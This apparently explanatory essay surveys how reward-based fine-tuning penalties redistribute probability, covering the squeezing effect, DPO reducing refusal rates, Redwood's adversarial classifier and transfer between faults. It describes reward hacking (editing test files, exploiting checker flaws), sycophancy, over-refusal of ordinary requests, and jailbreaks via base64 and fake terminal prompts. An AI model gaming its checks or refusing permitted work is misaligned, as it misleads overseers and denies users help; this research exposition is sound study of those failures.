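# Whether reward-based fine-tuning generalises beyond its training cases, and how penalising bad outputs can make failures worse

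## Reward-based fine-tuning and the two claims about it

Reward-based fine-tuning trains a language model further so that highly scored outputs become more likely and poorly scored ones less likely. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and refuses harmful requests. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on people's judgements of the model's answers. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

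In reward-based fine-tuning, developers can score only a finite number of outputs, but users can type anything. Two claims about its effects date from ChatGPT's first weeks. The first is that penalising a bad output also makes similar outputs rarer, but only up to a point. The second is that penalising one kind of fault can push a model towards a different kind. Both claims are about how training changes the probabilities of outputs, so it helps to know how a model assigns those probabilities and how a reward affects them.

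### Where the rewards come from

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next; the system draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the three tokens of a reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the reply has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Researchers call a model described this way a policy, and write π(y | x) for the probability of output y given prompt x. The same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, written θ) produce the probabilities of every answer to every prompt, so training on one sentence can change the probability of another.

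A newly pretrained language model has learned to predict text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that OpenAI later reused for ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, four to nine at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is.

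Rankings turn into numbers through a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r is the reward, the chance that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. The resulting model is usable but imprecise. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models picked the preferred answer in 69.6% of cases when tested on contractors whose choices had been left out of the training data.

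Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe two sources of reward other than people. An AI judge can replace the contractors, or a program can check the output, either by running unit tests on the model's code or by comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known solution. Automatic checks are harder to dispute than a learned score, but they are narrow, because a program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess and a sound derivation the same reward. Wang and colleagues treat rewards from all three sources as proxy rewards, measurable stand-ins for what the developers want.

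### How a reward changes the model

Once an answer has a score, training shifts the parameters according to a short rule, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, puts at the centre of the whole method:

change in θ ∝ A(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The first factor, A, is the advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward of comparable answers. The second factor, the gradient of the log probability, is the direction to move the parameters to make the answer more likely. The update therefore makes the answer more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

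The rule follows from trying to raise the average reward, which is the sum of π(y | x) × r(x, y) over all possible answers y. The gradient of this sum contains ∇π, and since ∇π = π × ∇ log π, it equals the average of r × ∇ log π over answers drawn from the model. This makes the method practical, because the average can be estimated from a few sampled answers without listing every possible one. Subtracting the average reward from r greatly reduces the noise in the estimate without changing its expected value. The expected value stays the same because the probabilities always add up to one, so the average of ∇ log π is zero and a constant multiplied by it drops out.

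The calculation uses only answers that the model produces during training, so it does not directly discourage a fault that never appears in them. The penalty for an answer also depends on how that answer compares with the others.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) makes this comparison explicit. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, the model writes a group of 64 answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of four contains an offensive sentence and gets −1 while the other three get 0, the average is −0.25. The offensive answer's advantage is then about −1.73 and each of the others' is about +0.58, so training makes those three more likely, even if they have other faults. If all four contain the offensive sentence and get −1, every advantage is zero and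 the model learns nothing from that group. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, describes the method as the most common choice for training open reasoning models with automatic checks. Ouyang and colleagues used an older, related method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which estimates the average with an extra network and limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy.

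Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with both the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train straight on pairs of answers, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), by minimising

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

π₀ is the model before this training, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and pushes harder on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out that weighting, the model could degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios.

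*DeepSeekMath* writes all these methods as the same gradient with different weights. Imitating good answers always uses a weight of 1, so it never directly lowers an answer's probability. Penalties come from methods that allow negative weights.

Most versions also include a term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned policy has moved from π₀. Rafailov and colleagues include this term because a reward model is accurate only on the sort of text it learned from, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. They also give the exact solution, a policy proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). Under this solution, a one-point penalty divides an answer's odds against an unpenalised answer by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000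 when β is 0.1, but no finite penalty brings its probability to zero. Real training runs stop well short of this solution. According to Lambert, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL term, and they are now bringing back somewhat different restraints for models that use tools.

### Alexander's essay

Scott Alexander made both claims in December 2022, in an essay about ChatGPT on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Journalists were competing to make the new chatbot say "I love racism", and OpenAI was trying to stop them. Alexander pictured testers asking provocative questions, and training that punished the model for offensive replies and rewarded it for polite refusals. Punishing "I love racism" should also make "I love sexism" less likely, because the model generalises from examples instead of just learning a list of banned sentences.

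Alexander added that "this still only goes so far." The essay's one figure comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence. By his account, it had to penalise six thousand bad outputs to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that another six thousand might halve it again. If that pattern held, a thousandfold reduction would take ten halvings and about sixty thousand examples, and the rate would still not be zero. This guess extrapolates from a single data point. The essay's better evidence is a set of odd failures that users had already found. ChatGPT would explain how to hotwire a car if the request was written in base 64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, and it would write stories about Hitler if the prompt began with what looked like a line from a computer terminal.

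Alexander returned to the point two years later in Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*. A model punished for lying about whether it finished a Python program on time might learn only not to lie about that, and miss the general rule against lying. The essay describes the result as a landscape with "peaks" of good conduct at the situations covered in training and "troughs" in the places furthest from them. Alexander presents this as the middle case, between a worst case in which the model only learns to repeat the right platitudes and a best case in which it acquires messy goals that still centre on good conduct.

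The claim about side effects starts from a guess that OpenAI's contractors were rewarding answers for being helpful and authoritative-sounding, for being true, and for being inoffensive. These goals can conflict. When ChatGPT did not know something, it made up an answer, which sounds more helpful than admitting ignorance. When asked about a difference between men and women as harmless as average height, it gave an inoffensive but false answer. According to the essay, careless training would only move the model "in a circle" around these faults, because penalising unhelpful answers produces more false ones, penalising false answers produces more offensive ones, and so on.

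Alexander did not know OpenAI's instructions, but the guess was close. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the team really cared about. In its announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) says it used the same methods with small changes to the data, and partly concedes both claims. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The model could also claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded.

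Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, found that several faults shrank together. Their fine-tuned models made up information in 21% of answers on tasks such as summarising a given text, against 41% for GPT-3. They produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect, and contractors preferred the largest model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. So fixing one fault does not always create another. But GPT-3 had never had this kind of training and had room to improve in every direction at once, whereas a cycle of swapping one fault for another would show up later, after the easy gains. Alexander also allowed for success. He wrote that some corrections would go round in circles and others would make the model a bit smarter, and that OpenAI might eventually reach the ordinary standard of computer security, where only a few determined experts can break in.

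### Three questions in place of two claims

The essay conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether a model trained to avoid a penalised behaviour also avoids closely related ones, whether good conduct transfers to new domains, and what side effects the penalty has.

Transfer to close relatives concerns the same fault in a slightly different form. The essay gives two kinds of example. "I love sexism" is a new output, while a request in base 64 is a new prompt for an output that training has already penalised. A model could handle one well and the other badly. To test for this transfer, an experimenter penalises some instances of a fault, holds others back, and counts how often the fault appears in the held-back cases.

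Transfer to new domains is a bigger step, for example from behaviour in a chat window to behaviour during a month of unsupervised programming. Alexander's later essay suggests that models may behave well on short tasks and badly on long ones, because nobody has time to train on many examples that each last a year. Some early evidence supports wide transfer. More than 96% of Ouyang and colleagues' training data was in English, yet their models followed instructions about computer code and sometimes instructions in other languages, which GPT-3 usually did not. But those trials were informal and tested whether models followed instructions, and honesty may not transfer in the same way.

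The side effects of a penalty are what the model does instead of the penalised behaviour, so measuring them means tracking faults that nobody penalised. Refusal is the familiar example. Lambert recalls a 2023 model that would not explain how to "kill" Python processes, a routine way to stop programs on a server. Such refusals have since become less common, and Lambert blames the balance developers struck in their data and guidelines more than the training method. If that is right, some of the circle that Alexander described reflects choices developers can revise. Part of it may be harder to remove because, according to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course, a reward model has to combine helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into one number. A gain on one can then hide a loss on another.

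A good result on one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a penalty could remove a fault in every wording and still leave a model that refuses half of users' requests.

The essay describes the models of 2022. Alexander thought ChatGPT was too limited to form any idea of its own training, whereas Wang and colleagues, in 2026, describe models that can reason about how evaluators judge them. Researchers have since studied all three questions in controlled experiments, which are a better test of Alexander's claims than the tricks users played on ChatGPT in its first month.

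## What one penalty does to a model's probabilities

A penalty makes one output less likely. The probabilities of all outputs add up to one, so others must become more likely, but the penalty contains no information about which ones should. The update rule moves most of the lost probability to outputs the model already gave high probability, whether or not they are good.

### Where the probability goes

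For every token k that could come next, a language model computes a score z_k, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training multiplies the advantage A by the gradient of the log probability of s, the output that the model produced. Since log p_s = z_s − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), raising z_k affects the first term only when k is s, and it increases the second term at a rate of p_k. The change in each logit is therefore

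change in z_k = η × A × (1[k = s] − p_k)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and 1[k = s] equals 1 for the output produced and 0 for every other output. When A is negative, the logit of s falls and every other logit rises in proportion to that output's current probability. An output at 60% gets six times the boost of an output at 10%.

Suppose a model has three possible replies to a prompt, each with its own logit. X is offensive and has a probability of 0.60, Y is false and has a probability of 0.30, and Z is a good answer with a probability of 0.10. The model produces Y and receives a penalty, with A = −1 and η = 1 (a far bigger step than real training takes, to make the effect visible). The logit of Y changes by −0.70, that of X by +0.60 and that of Z by +0.10. The new probabilities are about 0.81 for X, 0.11 for Y and 0.08 for Z. The penalty made Y less likely,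 but it also raised the probability of the offensive reply by about a third and lowered that of the good answer. Z's probability fell even though its logit rose, because X's logit rose more. A second penalty on Y would take X to 0.93 and Z to just under 0.05.

For a small step there is a simple test of which outputs gain. Subtracting the average change in the logits from each output's own change shows that output k gains from a penalty on s only if

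p_k + p_s > Σⱼ pⱼ²

The right-hand side measures how concentrated the probabilities are, and here it is 0.46. With a penalty on Y, the left-hand side for Z is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, so Z loses probability. If the model had produced X and been penalised for it, the left-hand side would be 0.70, and Z would rise to 0.12. Penalising a common fault frees enough probability for the good answer to gain some, but when the fault is rarer, most of the freed probability goes to the output that was already most likely.

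A single draw is only part of the story, because the model will sometimes produce X or Z instead. Output s comes up with probability p_s and earns reward r_s, so averaging the update over all possible draws gives

average change in z_k = η × p_k × (r_k − mean reward)

If only Y carries a penalty of −1, the mean reward is −0.30. X and Z are both above the mean, and X's logit rises six times as much as Z's. If X also carries that penalty, the mean reward is −0.90 and only Z is above it.

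| | X (offensive) | Y (false) | Z (good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| One penalty on a sampled Y | 0.808 | 0.110 | 0.082 |
| Average step, penalty on Y only | 0.675 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| Average step, penalty on X and Y | 0.585 | 0.302 | 0.113 |

Penalising both faults makes Z more likely relative to both X and Y. After one step, the odds of X against Z fall from 6 to about 5.2, and those of Y against Z fall from 3 to about 2.7. Y's own probability barely changes in this step because X loses more, but repeated steps move Z's probability towards 1. The speed depends on Z's starting probability. The first step raises Z's logit by p_Z × (1 − p_Z), which is 0.09 here. If Z had started at 0.001, the rise would be about ninety times smaller.

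### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this pattern the squeezing effect. They proved that penalising one output of a simple softmax classifier makes that output less likely and makes whichever other output was most likely beforehand more likely. Usually, though not always, likely outputs gain probability and unlikely ones lose it, and the effect is worse when the model is already very confident or the penalised output was already improbable. The inequality above shows why: if the most likely output has a probability of 0.9 and the penalised output 0.001, the right-hand side is at least 0.81, which only the most likely output can exceed.

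Direct preference optimisation (DPO) often creates these conditions. When people or another model wrote the training pairs, the rejected reply may be something the model would almost never have produced. Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 such pairs and tracked the probabilities of various replies to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, all the tracked replies became less likely, including the preferred ones. The lost probability went to the text formed by taking the model's most likely token at each step. The log probability of this text rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. The most likely tokens don't necessarily make a good reply, and Ren and Sutherland suggest this is why models sometimes start repeating phrases.

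The three-output example leaves out the fact that a real network shares its parameters across texts, so a penalty on one reply also affects replies that the network represents in a similar way. In their experiment, ChatGPT's rephrasings of the rejected replies lost probability faster than its rephrasings of the preferred ones, although neither set was in the training data. A penalty therefore also lowers the probability of some similar texts, while raising the probability of the output that was already most likely.

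In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain the effect through the curvature of the loss. Ordinary training shrinks the gap between the model's probabilities and the target, and shrinks it fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. A penalty reverses the sign of the update, so the gap grows fastest in those same directions. They reproduced the effect in a three-class classifier by training it to choose class 0 and then penalising it for class 1. The penalty made classes 1 and 2 less likely and class 0 more likely.

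In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured this damage in Pythia-410M, a small open language model. After DPO on chat data, the log probability of preferred replies had fallen by 11.9, which makes a typical preferred reply about 150,000 times less likely. The log probability of rejected replies had fallen by 26.4 and that of unrelated replies by 27.6, while that of the model's most likely output had risen by 5.9. The training had still succeeded by DPO's measure, because the gap between preferred and rejected replies had widened by 14.5. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, also traces the problem to "easy negatives", rejected replies that the model can already distinguish from preferred ones.

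Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs should suffer less from squeezing, because the model rarely produces an improbable output that could then be penalised. But Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing still happens once a few outputs dominate. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the share of competition problems it could solve at least once in 128 attempts did not rise steadily with more training. They attribute this to probability concentrating on its most probable answers.

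### When training to refuse led to fewer refusals

In the examples so far, the good answer lost probability to an answer that was already the most likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that DPO can also move probability from a preferred reply to one with the opposite meaning. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for any fall in the probability of preferred replies during preference training. Some later papers treat this term as a synonym for "squeezing effect", but Razin and colleagues explain the fall differently.

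In their simplest experiment, a single prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answers were one word long. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely. The softmax alone cannot produce this result. For two single tokens after the same prompt, the p_k terms from the reward and the penalty cancel out. The logit of "No" would rise, that of "Never" would fall, and all others would stay the same, so the probability of "No" would have to rise.

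Training that changes one token's logit also changes others, because they all depend on the same list of numbers, h, which represents the text so far. Each token k has its own list, W_k, and its logit is the inner product of h and W_k. Training the model to prefer y⁺ to y⁻ moves h in the direction W_y⁺ − W_y⁻, so the logit of any token k changes in proportion to the inner product of W_k with that difference. For example, if each list were a single number on a scale from negative to affirmative, "Never" might be −3, "No" −2 and "Yes" +2. One step of training to prefer "No" to "Never" would then move h by +1, changing the logit of "Never" by −3, that of "No" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +2. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. When two replies are nearly the same, the parts they share cancel out, and the remaining difference can point in almost any direction.

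Razin and colleagues then tried this with safety training. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two replies to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above other replies, and used a reward model to choose between two replies of the same type. DPO on these pairs was meant only to teach refusal, but on the training prompts Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on prompts held back for testing.

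The models already refused so often that, for more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals. Training therefore mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal over another, as with "No" and "Never", and probability moved to replies that complied. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, the refusal rate still fell. It also fell with pairs of two compliant replies, which is less surprising because the preferred reply in such a pair complies with the harmful request.

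To prevent this, they removed pairs whose two replies were too similar. They scored each pair by adding up the model's internal representations of each reply, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred reply's sum. In a separate test on general chat data, this score correctly ranked subsets of the data by how far the preferred replies' probability would fall, while the number of edits between the two replies did not. For the refusal data, they used a version of the score adjusted for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates. Adding a term that directly rewards imitating the preferred reply also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

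These were small models from 2024, trained with one family of methods. DPO had often worked well for general instruction-following, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless there because the probability moves to replies about as good as the preferred one. In the refusal experiment, developers penalised only the outputs they meant to penalise and had the labels mostly right, but training still increased the behaviour they were trying to remove.

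### Training on penalties alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested training on penalties alone, which should be useless or worse if penalties only move probability to whatever the model already favours. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, write eight answers to each of 7,500 problems, and a program compared the final answers with the known solutions. They trained one version of the model only on its wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and another only on its right answers, each with a reward of +1. They compared both versions with models trained using GRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which use right and wrong answers together.

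They measured pass@k, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows what share of the problems the model can still solve when given many attempts. The table gives their results on MATH, a standard set of problems, and on AIME 2025, a much harder competition.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
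|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

Training with penalties alone produced almost all of the accuracy gain on MATH, and the model kept the ability to find rarer solutions, which it lost when trained with rewards alone. The rise from 46.7% to 53.3% on AIME 2025 is only two more problems out of 30, and on MATH the untrained model had left little room for improvement at 256 attempts. But the penalty-only model never scored below its starting point at any number of attempts, whereas GRPO did on MATH. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later reported similar results. Averaged over five mathematics tests, penalty-only training scored 48.6% on the first attempt, compared with 48.7% for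 GRPO, and did slightly better than GRPO over many attempts.

Zhu and colleagues explain their result with the same softmax update that produces squeezing. Their formula has an extra factor of p_s because they differentiate the probability instead of its logarithm, but the directions are the same. Penalising a wrong token raises the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities the model already gives them. If the model is already fairly good at mathematics, many of those alternatives are right. When a token's probability is close to 1, the penalty on it is small, so penalising a wrong answer written in good English does little harm to the model's English. Once the model stops getting a problem wrong, the penalties for that problem stop. Training with rewards alone keeps raising the probability of solutions the model has already found, at the expense of others that might also work.

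Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size. Performance with penalties alone also began to decline after several hundred training steps. Zhu and colleagues got more stable results by restoring the rewards at a tenth of their usual weight. The resulting model matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH and solved 56.7% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts.

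### When a penalty helps

The three-output example accounts for both sets of results. Z's probability rises when training penalises every wrong output, but it rises quickly only if Z was reasonably likely to begin with. Zhu and colleagues' experiment met both conditions. The untrained model already solved 63% of the MATH problems on its first attempt, and the checker marked every wrong final answer as wrong, so training would soon penalise any wrong answer that became more likely after another was penalised. Many faults have no such checker. If a detector labels only some of them, training matches the third row of the first table, where the unlabelled fault becomes more likely.

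Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* that when the right answer starts out improbable, training reinforces the model's most confident answers, even when these may be wrong, because the model almost never produces a correct solution to learn from. Average accuracy rose throughout their runs, but after about 300 steps the model solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each than it had before training. Their training used ordinary reinforcement learning, not penalties alone, so squeezing is only part of the explanation. They also found that learning to solve some problems made correct solutions to others less likely.

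Even when every wrong answer is labelled, the label can cover steps that were right. This matters for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), Deng, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train models to answer questions with the help of a search engine. When the final answer was wrong, the training penalised every token the model had written, including its search queries. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer's search, so the penalties also fell on a step the model needed. Correct answers slowly became less likely from about step 60, while rewards were still rising. After step 120 their probability dropped sharply and the training run collapsed. Deng and colleagues also showed mathematically that correct answers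 are most at risk of becoming less likely when the wrong ones are improbable and the network represents the two similarly. The first condition is Ren and Sutherland's and the second is that of Razin and colleagues, here combined in the type of training now common for agents.

The three-output example also assumes that developers want the outputs that go unpenalised. If training never penalises declining to answer, for instance, probability can shift to declining instead.

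### Weakening or redirecting the penalty

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to train the model, before DPO, to imitate the rejected replies as well as the preferred ones. The rejected replies are then no longer improbable when DPO penalises them, so the penalties squeeze less. The model was slightly worse than the standard version before DPO, but after four passes ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred its replies 69% of the time. The benefit doesn't seem reliable. When Mouiche and Bahi applied the same remedy to Pythia-410M, preferred replies fell by 12.2, slightly more than the 11.9 without it, although unrelated replies fared somewhat better.

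Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the penalty on any rejected reply that has already become improbable. They multiply the rejected term in the DPO loss by

g = σ(α × (s − τ))

where s is the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities, σ is the logistic function, τ is 0.10 and α is 50. A reply whose tokens average well above 10% gets nearly the full penalty, one at exactly 10% gets half, and one near zero gets less than 1%. With this change, preferred replies gained 1.2 in log probability instead of losing 11.9, and unrelated replies lost between 1.4 and 3.9, depending on the version, instead of 27.6. The gap between preferred and rejected replies widened less, by about 8.5 instead of 14.5, which suggests that much of the original gap came from pushing down replies that the model was never going to give.

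Luo and colleagues keep the penalty but change where they calculate the gradient. They first shift the weights of the model's last layer slightly, in a direction chosen to counteract the growth along steep directions, and then compute the update from there. This adds almost no overhead to training, and it improved DPO on three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. For search agents, Deng and colleagues add a term that acts only when a step in the agent's work has become less likely, and only on the tokens responsible. Training no longer collapsed, and results across seven question-answering tests were 45% better than with plain GRPO for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% better for a 7-billion-parameter one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a score that could identify harmful tokens in GRPO before the update takes place.

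Other methods are designed to control where the probability goes. When training penalises a token, Wang, Li and colleagues also push probability towards the eight tokens that the original model rated most likely at that point, excluding the penalised token. They chose eight after checking 1,000 mathematics problems, where the next token of the reference solution was the model's most likely token 84% of the time and among its top eight 97% of the time. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method raised average first-attempt accuracy from GRPO's 48.7% to 50.7%, and the share of problems solved within many attempts from 76.6% to 78.1%. The usual restraint, a KL divergence term, lowered both figures.

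Huo and colleagues alternate reinforcement learning with a phase where the model imitates a sample of its own earlier answers, favouring improbable ones. The imitation phase spreads probability across more answers again before the next round of reinforcement learning. On one set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 63% within 128 attempts, ten percentage points more than with GRPO alone.

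A model can also be prepared before reinforcement learning so that penalties shift probability towards good alternatives. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) prove that when several tokens share most of the probability, the probability lost by a penalised token goes mainly to the others. This squeezing is useful if the others are the first steps of different valid solutions. The researchers therefore had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 64 correct solutions to each of about 7,000 school mathematics problems, using different problem-solving strategies, and trained it on these before GRPO. On six tests, the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts rose by 2% to 7% compared with GRPO alone.

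All of these remedies work only if the original model had good alternatives to protect or developers can generate some. When Wang, Li and colleagues applied their method to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is weaker at mathematics than the Qwen models, it recovered only part of the performance lost under GRPO. With many attempts per problem, the original model solved 55.1% of problems, compared with 43.8% after GRPO and 47.1% with the redirected penalties.

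## Whether avoiding a labelled behaviour spreads to its close relatives

Developers can penalise only the outputs that appear in training, so a penalty is useful mainly for its effect on outputs that don't appear there. That effect depends on how closely those outputs resemble the penalised one.

### Degrees of nearness

Suppose a model earns a reward when the program it writes passes a set of tests. It edits the test file so that every test passes instead of solving the problem, and the developers penalise it for this. The closest relative of this fault is the same trick with small changes, such as a different file name or different code in the edit. A more distant relative is cheating by another method, such as leaving the tests alone and changing the problem to one with an easy answer. A related fault in another task, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion to get a good rating,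 is more distant still.

A person would order the faults this way, but in training what matters is how far two outputs depend on the same parameters. Under the update rule, a small training step on output y to prompt x changes the log probability of any other output y′, to any prompt x′, by about

η × A × ⟨∇ log π(y′ | x′), ∇ log π(y | x)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the same parameter changes make both outputs more likely. If it is positive, penalising y also makes y′ less likely.

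This is one reason a penalty might make a related behaviour less likely without eliminating it. Suppose two ways of cheating, y and y′, each start with a probability of 10%, and the inner product between them is 0.3 times that of y with itself throughout training. Once penalties have lowered the log probability of y by 5, its probability is 0.07%, and the penalties stop because the model hardly ever produces y. The log probability of y′ has fallen by only 1.5, so its probability is still 2.2%.

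In the formula, a reward and a penalty differ only in the sign of A, so an experiment in which a rewarded fault spreads is indirect evidence that the effect of penalising that fault would spread too. It is indirect because real training takes many steps and a model has to produce a fault before anyone can penalise it.

Developers usually check training by testing the model on cases set aside at random. This works for reworded faults if the training cases are varied enough, but it is a weak test for faults that use other methods or occur in other tasks. Suppose a model has stopped editing test files but still changes the problem whenever it can, which is in one case in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of including none of those cases. If the related fault belongs to a task outside the training data, the test will never include it.

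*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former researcher on neural network models of the brain, adds that a new case can be unfamiliar in some respects and not in others. If a network learns to recognise forks from examples with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is new but falls between familiar cases. A six-tined fork lies outside the training range in one respect, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is new in several. The essay compares most evaluations of AI models to showing the network a new fork of a familiar design.

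### What Redwood's experiment measured

Alexander's figure of six thousand penalised outputs came from an experiment whose design differed from his description. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Redwood's 2022 paper on the project by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, describes one language model that continued stories by a sentence and a second, much smaller model that rejected any sentence in which someone got hurt. The researchers did not train the story-writing model to avoid violence. They trained only the second model, a classifier with 304 million parameters, on the adversarial examples, and it learned from people's labels, not from rewards.

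To find the classifier's weaknesses, contractors tried to write passages that described an injury but that the classifier rated as less than 5% likely to contain one. They wrote 1,492 by hand and another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. These 6,396 passages are probably the "six thousand" of the popular account, although labellers judged only about 3,700 of them injurious. The researchers also added 12,514 paraphrases by GPT-3.

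After this adversarial training, contractors using the tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. Without the tool, they took 44 minutes, up from 20. The training therefore roughly halved the number of failures a person could find in an hour. On ordinary story text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. The original classifier thus caught more than 99.9% of injuries in that test, even though a contractor using the tool could get one past it in an average of 13 minutes.

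Avoidance spread a little. Training on the handwritten passages and the paraphrases slowed the later, tool-assisted attack, even before the classifier was trained on any examples of that attack. The passages that beat the final classifier also beat the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that training left old weaknesses in place rather than creating new ones.

Redwood Research later added a note to its announcement of these results, calling the tone "overly positive". Further tests had shown that the classifier had not even learned its own adversarial examples. With the cut-off at 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the held-back tool-assisted passages as harmless, though most described injuries. In the main experiment it had rejected anything it rated more than about 0.2% likely to describe an injury, including a quarter of harmless sentences. One researcher needed about 40 minutes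 to write a description of a graphic injury that still got through. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style.

The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how far avoidance spreads in a large model trained with rewards. Alexander's extrapolation to ten halvings also has no basis, because the failure rate on ordinary text had not halved once.

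### Another way to cheat

More recent experiments use cheating on programming tasks, where researchers can count the distinct ways a model cheats. In most of these experiments, they train a model to cheat and observe where the cheating spreads.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 programming problems whose answer-checking code has 26 kinds of exploitable flaw. In *Investigating reward hacking*, its researchers trained models to imitate examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

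The two models became about equally able to cheat in new ways, but only one became inclined to. Training mostly made them more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. How closely related two kinds of exploit are therefore seems to depend on the model, and a developer who penalises 13 kinds can't assume that the other 13 will become rarer too. This experiment trained the models by imitation. When EleutherAI tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to.

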